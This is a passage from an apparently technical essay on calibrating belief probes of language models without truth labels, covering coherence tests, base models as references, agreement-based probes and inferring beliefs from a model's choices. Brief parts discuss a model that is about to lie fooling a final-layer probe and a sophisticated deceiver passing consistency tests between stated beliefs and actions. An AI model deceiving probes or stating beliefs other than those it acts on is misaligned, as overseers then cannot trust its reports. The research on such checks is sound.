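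Temperature scaling always keeps the probabilities of a statement and its negation adding up to 1, but it can change the total for a partition into three or more possibilities. If the model gives each of three possibilities a probability of one third, a temperature of 2 changes all three reports to 0.41 and raises their total to 1.24. Even a temperature of 1.1, which changes 0.9 only to 0.88, raises this total to 1.04.

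Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, published a proof of essentially this result, using many equally likely events instead of continuity. They credit earlier versions to several authors, including the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld in 1985. Their paper is about human forecasters whose probabilities are coherent but don't match the facts. Their theorem implies that if you correct such probabilities with a single curve, so that every 80% becomes 70%, for example, the results can't all obey the laws of probability. The only exception is a curve that changes nothing.

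The same conflict applies to belief probes. If a model is coherent but overconfident, a faithful probe is coherent too. If the model's beliefs are varied enough, rescaling all the probe's outputs with one curve to fit truth labels must break coherence somewhere. A probe of such a model cannot both be calibrated to the world and preserve the model's degrees of belief, as in the earlier example of a model that was 0.9 sure of statements that were true 70% of the time.

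### Where the assumptions can fail

That example also shows why the test needs varied partitions. Suppose that in every partition, the model gives 0.9 to one statement and 0.05 to each of the other two, and that the 0.9 statement is true 70% of the time. A probe calibrated to the world would report 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. These add up to 1, and its reports for each statement and its opposite can too, so the probe passes although it doesn't report the model's beliefs. It would fail on a partition with beliefs of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, provided that higher beliefs always get higher reports. The probe reports a 0.1 belief as 0.3, because that is the model's belief in the opposite of a 0.9 statement. The two 0.1 beliefs therefore get 0.6 in total, and the probe would have to report the 0.8 belief as 0.4 to pass. But the 0.8 belief must get a higher report than its opposite, and those two reports must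 add up to 1, so it gets more than 0.5 and the total for the partition is above 1.1.

Near-certain beliefs are even less useful for this test. If a model assigns a probability near 1 to one statement and near 0 to the others, the reports add up to about 1 for any continuous h with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Simple facts about cities are likely to produce many such beliefs, so good coherence on them is little evidence of how the probe behaves in the middle of the scale. Potash avoided this problem by choosing questions whose correct probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.9.

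The derivation also fails if the distortion varies between statements. Kadane and Fischhoff describe a forecaster who predicts rain too often. Lowering the probability of rain from 80% to 70% and raising the probability of no rain from 20% to 30% keeps the numbers coherent, because the correction depends on the event as well as on the number. Similarly, a probe could report coherent probabilities other than the model's, such as those of a typical newspaper reader, and pass every test.

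Researchers can partly check for a shared distortion without labels, because two wordings of the same claim should get the same probability. Dies and colleagues found that in their alternative method, changing "x and P" to "P and x" altered the estimated probabilities. A single distortion h, applied to one fixed set of beliefs, therefore can't describe the outputs. The result doesn't show whether the rewording changed what the model believes, how the probe reads it, or both.

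The remaining assumption is that the model has coherent beliefs to read. Evidence from models' outputs is mixed. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. In one set of items, the labels were that a sentence follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked Jev separately whether it applied and whether it did not, then checked the answers against one another without using the correct labels.

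Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as random variation between repeated calls would explain. The gap was largest when Jev was unsure. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Its probabilities for "not X" and "one of the other two labels", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060 on average.

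Li and colleagues used two methods to get probabilities from the language model Qwen3.8-27B for the same questions. The first method used the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word. The probabilities of a statement and its negation then had a total that differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model answered "no" to both in 196 of 480 pairs. The second method asked the model to write out a probability, which reduced the average difference to 0.122. The totals averaged below 1 with the first method and above 1 with the second.

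The incoherence of a model's answers therefore depends partly on how researchers extract them, so it need not reflect incoherent beliefs. Similarly, a probe's outputs may be incoherent because it measures coherent beliefs inaccurately or because it measures incoherent beliefs accurately. If the beliefs are incoherent, an accurate probe's outputs should be too, and forcing them to obey the laws of probability would make them less accurate as measurements of belief.

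### Coherent beliefs can be false

Even if a probe passed every test and every assumption held, its probabilities might still be inaccurate. A model could be 99% sure that Bissau is in Congo and 1% sure that it isn't, which is coherent but inaccurate. Andrews notes that an agent can satisfy all the axioms of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

We also can't learn whether a coherent agent's beliefs are calibrated by asking the agent, because it will expect them to be. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves this for a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome the next. We can select days by any rule that uses only information available before each outcome, such as selecting every day on which the forecast was about 30%. If the number of selected days keeps growing, the forecaster must be certain that the frequency of rain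 on those days will approach the average forecast for them.

Suppose a coherent forecaster states a temperature each day that they think the next day's high is equally likely to be above or below. They must then treat the results like tosses of a fair coin, whatever has happened so far. If the high is above the stated temperature on 80% of a thousand days, they must regard this as an extraordinary coincidence and still give even odds the next day. A sensible person would instead conclude that the forecasts were too low. Dawid saw this as a serious problem for the theory of coherence, because no realistic forecaster would have such faith in their own calibration.

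The theorem relies on the forecaster learning the outcomes, but a model that judges a list of statements usually doesn't learn which are true. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) found that, without feedback, a forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of events it treats as interchangeable only if it also considers them independent. Suppose a model is 0.9 sure of each of 1,000 statements from one textbook, because it thinks there is a 90% chance that they are all true and a 10% chance that they are all false. Given those beliefs, the fraction of true statements must be 1 or 0, so 0.9 can't match it. But the model still expects 900 true statements on average, so its beliefs give it no reason to change the 0.9.

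In the experiment by Li and colleagues, exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so it follows logically that exactly a third of the 480 statements of the form "the label is X" are true. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 0.380, which is too high by 0.047. The researchers could establish this calibration error without knowing any of the correct labels. The same check works for a probe on any complete set of alternatives. However, it tests only the average, so a probe that gave every statement a probability of one third would pass.

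## Borrowing calibration from a second model

Li and colleagues could detect Jev's calibration error without labels because logic fixed the share of true statements at one third. Usually nothing fixes that share, but a second model can help estimate it. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with a strong model whose probabilities are unreliable and a weaker model that they assume is calibrated. They correct the strong model where the two sets of probabilities can't both be right.

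This method, like most work in this area, adjusts the confidence a model gives with its answers. Applying it to belief probes is an extrapolation, although a related method, BaseCal, is close to a probe.

### When two models can't both be calibrated

Suppose two models forecast whether investments will double in value. The strong model gives a probability of 0.1 for half of the investments (group A) and 0.7 for the other half (group B), which implies that 40% will double. The weaker model, called the reference, always gives 0.5, which implies that 50% will. We therefore know, without seeing any outcomes, that at most one of the models is calibrated.

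An outsider could make money from this contradiction if each model traded bets at its own probabilities. For each investment, a bet pays 1 if the investment doubles. The outsider buys it from the strong model at 0.1 or 0.7 and sells it to the reference at 0.5. This earns 0.4 on each investment in group A and loses 0.2 on each one in group B, an average profit of 0.1 whichever investments double. Each model may be coherent by itself, unlike the single agent in de Finetti's argument, whose incoherent probabilities led to a sure loss.

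Let S be the strong model's report, R the reference's report, and Y the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Kong and colleagues call the models mutually calibrated if some joint distribution of S, R and Y matches how often each pair of reports occurs and also satisfies

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every s,

P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every r.

We can check this condition without labels, because doing so only requires counting pairs of reports. The name is slightly misleading, because two mutually calibrated models may both be badly miscalibrated. Mutual calibration means only that the models' reports are consistent with both being calibrated.

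Kong and colleagues proved that, if the reference model is calibrated, we can correct the strong model's reports in a way guaranteed to improve a proper score exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated. This condition is necessary because, if some joint distribution makes both models calibrated, the strong model's probabilities may already be right, and then any change would make the expected score worse.

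The other half constructs a correction, which the investment example can illustrate. Let a and b be the actual frequencies of doubling in groups A and B. If the reference is calibrated, half of all the investments double, so a + b = 1. The strong model's reports, 0.1 and 0.7, add up to only 0.8. The closest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.2 and 0.8, so the method replaces the reports with these numbers. The average Brier score then falls by

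½[(0.1 − a)² − (0.2 − a)²] + ½[(0.7 − b)² − (0.8 − b)²] = 0.1(a + b) − 0.09 = 0.01.

The gain depends on the unknown frequencies only through their sum, which the reference fixes at 1, so the gain is 0.01 whatever the individual frequencies are. In more complicated cases the gain can vary, but it is never less than the squared distance the reports have moved. For other proper scores, a different measure of distance replaces squared distance.

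This guarantee is limited. If every investment in group A doubles and none in group B does, the strong model ranks the groups backwards, and the correction only improves its Brier score from 0.65 to 0.64. The guarantee also doesn't cover expected calibration error (ECE). If 10% of group A and 90% of group B double, the strong model's probability of 0.1 for group A was right, but the correction raises it to 0.2. The ECE is 0.1 before and after the correction.

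A constant reference can correct only the strong model's average, so it can't detect ordinary overconfidence. Suppose the reference always gives 0.5 and the strong model gives 0 and 1 equally often. If all the strong model's forecasts came true, both models would be perfectly calibrated. They are therefore mutually calibrated, and the method changes nothing even if the strong model is guessing.

The reference can reveal overconfidence only if it separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Suppose the reference gives 0.3 and 0.7 equally often, while the strong model gives 0.05 and 0.95 equally often. If both models sort the cases into the same two groups, the true frequencies must be 0.3 and 0.7, and the method adopts those numbers.

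Even if the two groupings are unrelated, the reference scores limit how many of the cases with a given strong-model score can be true. In that case, half of the cases the strong model scores at 0.95 have a reference score of 0.3. Only 30% of all cases with that reference score are true. Since the strong model scores half of them at 0.95, at most 60% of that half can be true. The remaining cases scored 0.95 could all be true, so at most 80% of all cases scored 0.95 are true, and the method lowers that score to 0.8. By the same reasoning, it raises 0.05 to 0.2.

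### Base models as references

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which tends to make it more accurate but overconfident. Base models are often better calibrated on exam questions, probably in part because their training loss is a proper score, which rewards accurate probabilities.

Kong and colleagues tested their method on models with 8 billion weights from three families, using each base model as the reference for its further-trained version. The further-trained models wrote out their reasoning before answering a multiple-choice question, while the base models answered immediately. A model's confidence was the probability it gave its chosen letter relative to the other letters. The researchers counted pairs of reports on 1,531 questions without using the correct answers, then applied the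 correction to 5,700 questions from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of exam questions. The table gives the ECEs.

| Model | Base model | Before correction | After correction | Temperature scaling with labels | Correction with an uninformative reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.115 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 | 0.245 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.150 |

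For Qwen, the correction did about as well as temperature scaling with labels, since the difference between 0.035 and 0.043 is within sampling error. Its accuracy stayed at about 82.5%, compared with 77.2% for the base model. However, temperature scaling had the better Brier score, 0.114 against 0.124. For LLaMA, the correction removed about half the calibration error, while temperature scaling removed most of it.

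The reference needs resolution as well as calibration, meaning that its confidence must help separate right answers from wrong ones. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the answer options and used a reference that gave each of the four a probability of 25%. This reference is calibrated by construction, because each option is correct a quarter of the time, but it hardly helped. Among the three real references, LLaMA's base model was the best calibrated and produced the worst correction, while Ministral's was the worst calibrated and produced the best. Kong and colleagues attribute LLaMA's result to its base model's unusually large number of low-confidence answers, which carried little information.

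Averaging the two models' confidences is much simpler than the correction, and it gave a better Brier score for all three families on this test, including 0.112 for Qwen. However, averaging has no guarantee, and it requires running the base model on every new question, whereas the correction, once computed, needs only the strong model. Averaging may have scored better because the base model's confidence on each new question provides extra information.

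### Calibrating where two models agree

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a base model to choose a strong model's temperature, in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. They found that the strong model becomes underconfident if the temperature is chosen to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the base model's, averaged over many unlabelled questions. This happens because the two models often choose different answers.

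Suppose the strong model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.3. Raising the temperature lowers 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, so an infinite temperature gives the best match on this question. Questions like this one raise the shared temperature. The base model's low probability is also a poor guide to the strong model's accuracy, since the strong model is more often right when they disagree.

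Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) addresses this problem by fitting the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. It reduced Gemma-3-12B's average ECE across 57 exam subjects from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.098 for temperature scaling with labels. The two models don't have to be related. Using Gemma's base model, DACA reduced the ECE of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a different architecture, from 0.212 to 0.070 on medical questions.

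Neither label-free method was always better in tests by Kong and colleagues. On MMLU-Redux, DACA's ECEs of 0.099 for Qwen and 0.091 for Ministral were worse than those of their correction, but its ECE of 0.045 for LLaMA was much better.

Even if the base model is perfectly calibrated over all questions, it can be underconfident on the ones DACA keeps, where the two models agree, because agreement is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the base model answers 100 questions, each with a confidence of 0.7, and 70 of its answers are right. The strong model might agree with 80 of the 100 answers, of which 64 are right, and disagree with the other 20, of which 6 are right. Accuracy on the agreed answers is then 80%, so a temperature that matches the strong model's confidence to the base model's 0.7 makes the strong model underconfident on them.

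DACA also discards a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *SupportCal* that the median rate of disagreement between strong and base models was 28.9% on medical questions and 46.7% on mathematics questions. When they put a random selection of the questions the models disagreed on back into the fit, calibration improved until about half were included, then got worse.

SupportCal therefore keeps every question but gives less weight to most of those on which the strong model and its base model disagree. It divides the probability the base model gives to the strong model's answer by the probability the base model gives to its own top answer. If these are 0.4 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.8. SupportCal then multiplies this by the average of the same ratio for a few other base models. If that average is 0.6, the question gets a weight of 0.48. Questions on which the strong model and its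 base model agree get a weight of 1.

SupportCal had an average ECE of 0.051 over 12 models on the medical questions, compared with 0.067 for DACA. On the mathematics questions, the averages over seven models were 0.057 for SupportCal and 0.078 for DACA. These gains are modest but consistent. One possible problem is that SupportCal looks at cases where the strong model and its own base model disagree, and selects the extra base models that most support the strong model's answers. This favours base models that share the strong model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

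### Mapping activations back to the base model

The methods so far change only output probabilities, and they were designed mainly for multiple-choice questions. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses base models, but for questions with free-form answers. Its first method runs the strong model's answer through the base model and averages the probabilities the base model gives to each token. This requires running a second model for every answer.

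Their second method, BaseCal-Proj, avoids that extra computation by working on activations. The researchers ran the same questions and answers through both models and saved the final-layer activations. They then trained a linear map, Wh + c, without truth labels, to turn the strong model's activations h into the base model's. To find the confidence in a new answer, they apply this map and pass the result through the base model's output layer, which computes the token probabilities.

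The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depended heavily on the dataset. The first four sets are free-form and the last is multiple choice.

| Questions | Model's own confidence | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
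| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

On trivia and exam questions, BaseCal-Proj nearly matched the method that uses labels. On the other three datasets, it removed about half of the expected calibration error (ECE), which stayed above 0.2. Running the full base model instead left a similar error, so most of the remaining error comes from the base model's confidence rather than from the linear map.

Tan and colleagues emphasise that BaseCal-Proj works about as well on a dataset it wasn't trained on, while the ECE of temperature scaling rises by an average of 0.089 when they fit it on one dataset and use it on another. But on the four free-form datasets, BaseCal-Proj's average ECE was about 0.20. Temperature scaling averaged 0.06 on the dataset that supplied the labels, which implies roughly 0.15 on the others. So even with labels from a different dataset, temperature scaling was better calibrated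 than BaseCal-Proj, which uses no labels.

BaseCal-Proj is the closest of these methods to a belief probe. Suppose we ask the model whether a statement is true and compare only the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. If u and v are the base model's output weights for those two words, the method gives

z = (u − v) · (Wh + c), p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Since z is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, this is an ordinary linear probe whose weights come from the base model instead of truth labels. Tan and colleagues did not test the probe in this form.

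Such a probe would have two weaknesses as a measure of belief. It reads the final layer, where the activations mostly determine the next word, so if the model is about to lie, the probe may report the lie. The map is also trained to reproduce the base model's activations. If further training has changed what the strong model believes, the map is likely to remove that change as if it were an error, and the probe will then report the base model's belief.

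### Reasoning models

Base models may be a poor source of confidence estimates for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and general questions and found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated.

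A comparison by Kong and colleagues suggests one reason. They kept the strong model's answer but replaced its confidence with the probability the base model gave to that answer. For Qwen on MMLU-Redux, this gave an ECE of 0.123, hardly better than the 0.127 from the strong model's own confidence. Yet the base model's confidence in its own answers had an ECE of only 0.031. Unlike the strong model, the base model had not reasoned before answering, so it may have given low probabilities to correct answers that it couldn't reach without reasoning.

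The LLaMA results fit this explanation. On the larger MMLU test, the same replacement gave an ECE of 0.113 in Kong and colleagues' experiments, where the strong model reasoned first. Tan and colleagues, who did not study complex reasoning, got 0.038 when they used the same base model to score the same strong model's answers. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

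Zollo and colleagues instead use a model's agreement with itself. They sample two answers to each unlabelled question and record whether the answers match. They then train a logistic probe on the activations at the end of the first answer to predict a match, and rescale its scores using isotonic regression on separate questions.

Comparing two answers to one question gives only a rough idea of how often the model would repeat its answer. If it would do so 70% of the time, the two answers match with probability 0.7. But over many questions with the same probe score, the share of matches approaches the model's average repeat rate. The method can therefore calibrate the probe to this rate without measuring it accurately for any single question.

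With 400 unlabelled questions for each combination of model and dataset, the label-free probe had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.083 against correct answers, compared with 0.197 for the models' own token probabilities and 0.051 for a similar probe trained and rescaled with truth labels. The label-free probe did better on mathematics (0.046) than on general questions (0.119).

Zollo and colleagues also prove that the probe's calibration error, measured against the model's rate of repetition, approaches zero as the number of questions grows. The theorem doesn't require the probe to be accurate, but halving its bound on the error takes about 64 times as many questions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the probe's confidence is calibrated to the truth. If the model repeats the same mistake every time, a probe that predicts repetition perfectly gives that mistake a confidence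 of 1.

Unlike the other methods, this one could establish that a probe is calibrated to a model's beliefs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* assumes that a model's degree of belief in an answer equals the probability that the model generates it. If that's right, the theorem guarantees that the probe becomes calibrated to those beliefs, on average over answers with the same score, without any truth labels. But as with the forecasting model, how often the model repeats an answer depends on how much randomness researchers allow in its choice of words, and it isn't obvious which setting reveals its beliefs.

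### Where ground truth comes back in

The theorem by Kong and colleagues uses no labels, but it assumes that the reference model is calibrated, which is an assumption about how often statements are true. If the two models are not mutually calibrated, at least one must be wrong. The reports alone don't show which one, so the choice of which model to correct depends on that assumption.

If the assumption is wrong, the correction can make the Brier score worse. In the investment example, suppose the true share of investments that double is r instead of 0.5. Then a + b = 2r, and the correction improves the Brier score by 0.2r − 0.09. It therefore helps only if r is above 0.45, the midpoint between the two models' averages. If only 40% of the investments double, the strong model's average was right, and the correction makes the Brier score 0.01 worse.

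In this example, the reference only has to be closer to the truth than the strong model is. Kong and colleagues also prove a general guarantee of improvement for imperfect references, but its condition is much stricter. Here, the reference's error would have to be below 0.0025.

The researchers suggest checking the reference with a small labelled sample if nothing else is known about it. In their experiments, confirming that a base model was better calibrated than the strong model took fewer than 200 labels on average for eight of the nine combinations of model and test, and 750 for the ninth. But 200 labels can also be enough to rescale the strong model directly, as Shen did with Platt scaling, so the method may save little labelling if a researcher needs labels to choose the reference.

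Statements nobody can check have no such labels, so the researcher has to assume that the reference model stays calibrated on them. Applying a calibrated probe to new statements requires the same assumption about the probe. The results of Tan and colleagues give reason to doubt that a reference model's calibration carries over. Llama's base model scored the strong model's answers with an ECE of 0.031 on TriviaQA but 0.296 on SQuAD, though both are sets of factual questions.

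Base models are also particularly weak on contested or widely misunderstood subjects. They are trained to predict what people write, including common myths, so using one as a reference could pull a more accurate model towards a popular error.

Researchers could still use mutual calibration to test a belief probe on unchecked statements. If the probe's scores average 0.6 and a reference's scores average 0.5, at least one of them is miscalibrated to the world. Passing the test is weak evidence of calibration, since two copies of the same probe always pass if their scores lie between 0 and 1.

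A probe can also fail the test even though it measures the model's beliefs accurately. If the model is overconfident, an accurate probe's output can differ from a calibrated reference, and adjusting the probe to match the reference would remove the evidence of that overconfidence.

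## Inferring degrees of belief from a model's choices

At best, a calibrated reference model makes a probe's outputs more accurate about the world. To check a probe against the language model's own degrees of belief, researchers need labels for those beliefs, which they might get from the model's choices. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in a 1926 essay, "Truth and Probability", that we can measure a degree of belief by the extent to which someone would act on it. He imagined standing at a crossroads, fairly sure which road was right, and seeing someone across the fields he could ask. The surer he was, the shorter the distance he would walk to ask.

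Bets make the measurement more exact. Suppose a bet wins r points if a statement is true and loses 1 point if it is false. For someone who believes the statement to degree p, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). A person who accepts the bet at r = 4 but declines it at r = 2 therefore has a degree of belief between 0.20 and 0.33.

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to a set of statements of which 70% are true. Either the probe overstates the model's confidence, or it accurately measures the confidence of an overconfident model. In principle, bets could show which. We could offer the model a bet on each statement that wins 1 point if the statement is true and loses 4 if it is false, which is worth taking only if the probability that the statement is true is above 0.8. A model that is 0.9 sure should accept the bet, and one that is 0.7 sure should decline. We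 don't need to know which statements are true to run this test.

A choice depends on what the chooser wants as well as on what they believe. Ramsey knew that some people dislike gambling and that an extra pound matters less to the rich, so he proposed measuring how much a person values each outcome before measuring their beliefs. It isn't clear that points have any value to a language model. In a small pilot, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet play money on their answers. Answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and those with tiny stakes were much less reliable. The stakes carried information about confidence, but they don't convert directly into probabilities, because the size of a stake also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. An agent that only wanted to maximise its expected winnings would put everything on any favourable bet.

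### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy sign of belief and combine many of them. The unknown in each of their cases is whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) is a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment has the higher average outcome. They asked nine models 16 questions about each case.

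Three of the questions ask how likely the event is, with the answer given as a number, on a verbal scale or as a choice between ranges. One asks for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, without further guidance. The other twelve specify when acting is worthwhile, by giving a probability threshold, how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, or what a bet wins and loses. For example, three of them call for the same choice because each implies a threshold of 20%: one states the threshold directly, one makes a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, and one offers a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1.

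The statistical model gives each case one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which stands for the language model's degree of belief. For each decision question,

log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z)

where b is positive, so a higher z always makes acting more likely. The language model acts half the time when the log-odds of z equal −a/b. A larger b makes the switch around this threshold sharper. If b is 3 and the threshold is 0.2, the language model acts 8% of the time when z is 0.1 and 89% of the time when z is one third.

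The statistical model assumes that the 16 answers are independent given z, so z has to account for any correlation between them. Estimating judges' accuracy from their agreement relies on a similar assumption, but there the hidden quantity is the truth. Here it is the language model's view, so a mistake shared by all 16 answers is part of what the researchers want to measure. They can fit z without truth labels.

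### Why choices alone leave the scale open

If we double the log-odds of every z, so that 0.8 becomes 0.94, and halve every b, the predicted choices stay the same. They also stay the same if we add a constant c to the log-odds of every z and subtract b × c from every a. With these formulas, decisions alone therefore determine the log-odds of the z values only up to a scale factor and an added constant, which are the two things Platt scaling adjusts.

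Smolin and Wilder remove this freedom by assuming that the probability a model states for a case equals z on average. The model's choices help determine which cases it finds more likely, but the probabilities assigned to those cases come from what it states. If a model acts on a belief of 0.7 but regularly states 0.9, this method will infer 0.9.

The payoffs could set the scale instead, as in Ramsey's approach, if models took them at face value. Smolin and Wilder checked this by estimating the value of z at which each model began to act and comparing it with the threshold in the instructions. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plotted, the two were close, so payoffs and stated probabilities imply nearly the same scale. In weaker models the thresholds depended on the framing and were often higher for bets than for equivalent decisions, so a scale based on bets would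 differ from one based on costs.

This comparison covers only the lower part of the scale, because the instructed thresholds were 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. A model that is 0.7 sure and one that is 0.9 sure should both act at all four, so these decisions do little to distinguish them. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) used costs that imply thresholds from 9% to 91%, including one at 83% that could separate the two.

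### How well one number predicts behaviour

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on some cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood questions and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success with the concordance index, which is the chance that the predictions correctly rank two cases with different answers. It extends AUROC to answers other than yes or no.

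For highly capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or allowing more flexible curves, made no detectable difference. When the researchers fitted the formulas on two ways of framing the decision and predicted the third, the AUROC for the best models was close to 1.

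For the best models, a single stated probability did nearly as well as all the other answers together, recovering over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. If the full set of answers gave an index of 0.95, for instance, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.905. For weaker models, it was a considerably worse summary.

Beliefs also changed as models reasoned. For 30 cases in each domain, the researchers sampled five passages of reasoning from Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for roughly half of the variation in a case's probabilities. A single z for a patient is therefore partly an average over different lines of reasoning.

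### Could the stated belief be the one acted on?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues test whether the probability a model states could be the one behind its decisions. They assume only that the model's preferences concern the action and the outcome, and that the model tends to choose what it expects to be better, with some randomness. They don't assume they know what those preferences are.

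The sufficiency test requires that, once we know the belief, the action adds no information about the outcome. Suppose a model states 0.3 for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 have it, compared with 10 of the other 60, the model's diagnoses distinguish between patients who were given the same number, so it must have used information that it left out of the 0.3. The test needs truth labels that show which patients are ill.

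The monotonicity test doesn't require knowing how a model values its options. The models could diagnose a patient with the disease, rule it out or defer. As a model's stated probability of disease rises, its choices should move towards actions that are relatively better if the patient has the disease. A computer searched for any set of relative values for the three options that would make the model's choices move this way consistently across five bands of stated probability.

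Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on language models from 2025, using four medical tasks. Two tasks used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's statistical models of feverish and crying children. All 16 combinations of language model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's action together, and recorded how much the squared error fell.

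| Model | Average fall in error from adding the action | Tasks with clearly monotone choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The fall was reliably above zero in only half of the 16 combinations, so many of the failures were small. Choices were clearly monotone in nine combinations and violated monotonicity in one, Llama on fever. The other six were consistent with choices that sometimes stayed the same but never moved the wrong way.

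A model can fail a sufficiency test without withholding anything. If it believes 0.34 about one patient and 0.26 about another, it may round both to 0.3, and its decisions can still reflect the difference. Rounding should have less effect on a number inferred from 16 answers. When Smolin and Wilder ran a sufficiency test on z, the average violation for highly capable models was below 5% of the outcome's base rate. For kidney disease, learning a decision changed the probability of disease by less than two percentage points on average. But they had inferred z partly from the decisions they were testing, which should make the test easier to pass.

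Neither test checks whether the probabilities a model states match the ones it acts on. Suppose a model states 0.9 whenever it acts on 0.7, and distorts its other stated probabilities without changing their order. Patients who shared a number before the distortion still share one, and a higher number still means a higher belief, so the test results don't change. The monotonicity test doesn't even establish that a higher stated risk means a higher belief. A model that diagnosed fewer patients as its stated risk rose could pass, because the test allows for an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses.

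Yamin and colleagues proved that when a model's preferences are unknown, no stricter test is possible using only stated beliefs, actions and outcomes. A model that passes both tests behaves exactly like some nearly rational agent that holds the stated beliefs. They compare passing to a failure to disprove the stated beliefs and acknowledge that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

### Calibrating a probe on inferred beliefs

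A researcher could calibrate a probe against inferred beliefs the same way they would against truth labels. They would run each case through the model, save the activations, and infer the model's degree of belief, z, from its answers in separate conversations. They would then rescale the probe's scores so that, for example, z averages 0.7 across the cases scored at 0.7. Because z is a degree rather than a yes or no, they could also compare it with the probe's score in each case, which would reveal errors that cancel out in the average.

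The activations and the answers should come from the same point in the model's reasoning. Smolin and Wilder showed how to arrange this by sampling 20 passages of reasoning for each case and asking all 16 questions after each passage. Answers that followed the same passage generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different passages. A researcher could save the activations at the end of each passage and give each passage its own z.

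No published probe seems to have been calibrated on beliefs inferred from choices. The closest work, *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), uses a model's ratings. Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rated, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. Linear probes were then trained to predict these ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without being asked a question. On ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1, the typical error for emotions was 0.09. The probes' outputs were systematically biased, and isotonic regression against the ratings largely corrected this. So a model's own judgements can serve as calibration labels, although a rating of how sad a story is isn't a degree of belief that a statement is true.

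Other researchers have used models' choices to train probes for preferences rather than beliefs. *Utility Engineering* (2025) trained probes on the values that models' choices implied. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two models choose between pairs of tasks and inferred from the choices how much each model valued each task. On new tasks, a linear probe's predictions correlated with these values at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Pushing Gemma's activations for two tasks in opposite directions changed how often it chose the favoured one from about 1% to 99%.

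This makes a similar probe for beliefs look feasible, but it doesn't test whether such a probe would be calibrated. Values inferred from choices have no natural zero or unit, so a preference probe only needs to correlate highly with them, whereas a belief probe has to output 0.7 when the model's degree of belief is 0.7. The preference probe also separated true statements from false ones, although Gilg and colleagues had not trained it to. A probe fitted to bets might likewise mix what the model believes with what it favours.

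Another risk is that the probe will learn only what the model is about to say. For the best models, z is close to a stated probability in both its scale and the information it contains. Miao and Ungar found that a probe on Qwen2.5-7B explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence but only 55% of the variance in accuracy. Stated confidence therefore seems easy to read from activations, and a probe trained on z might read that instead of an underlying belief.

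### When choices are a poor guide to belief

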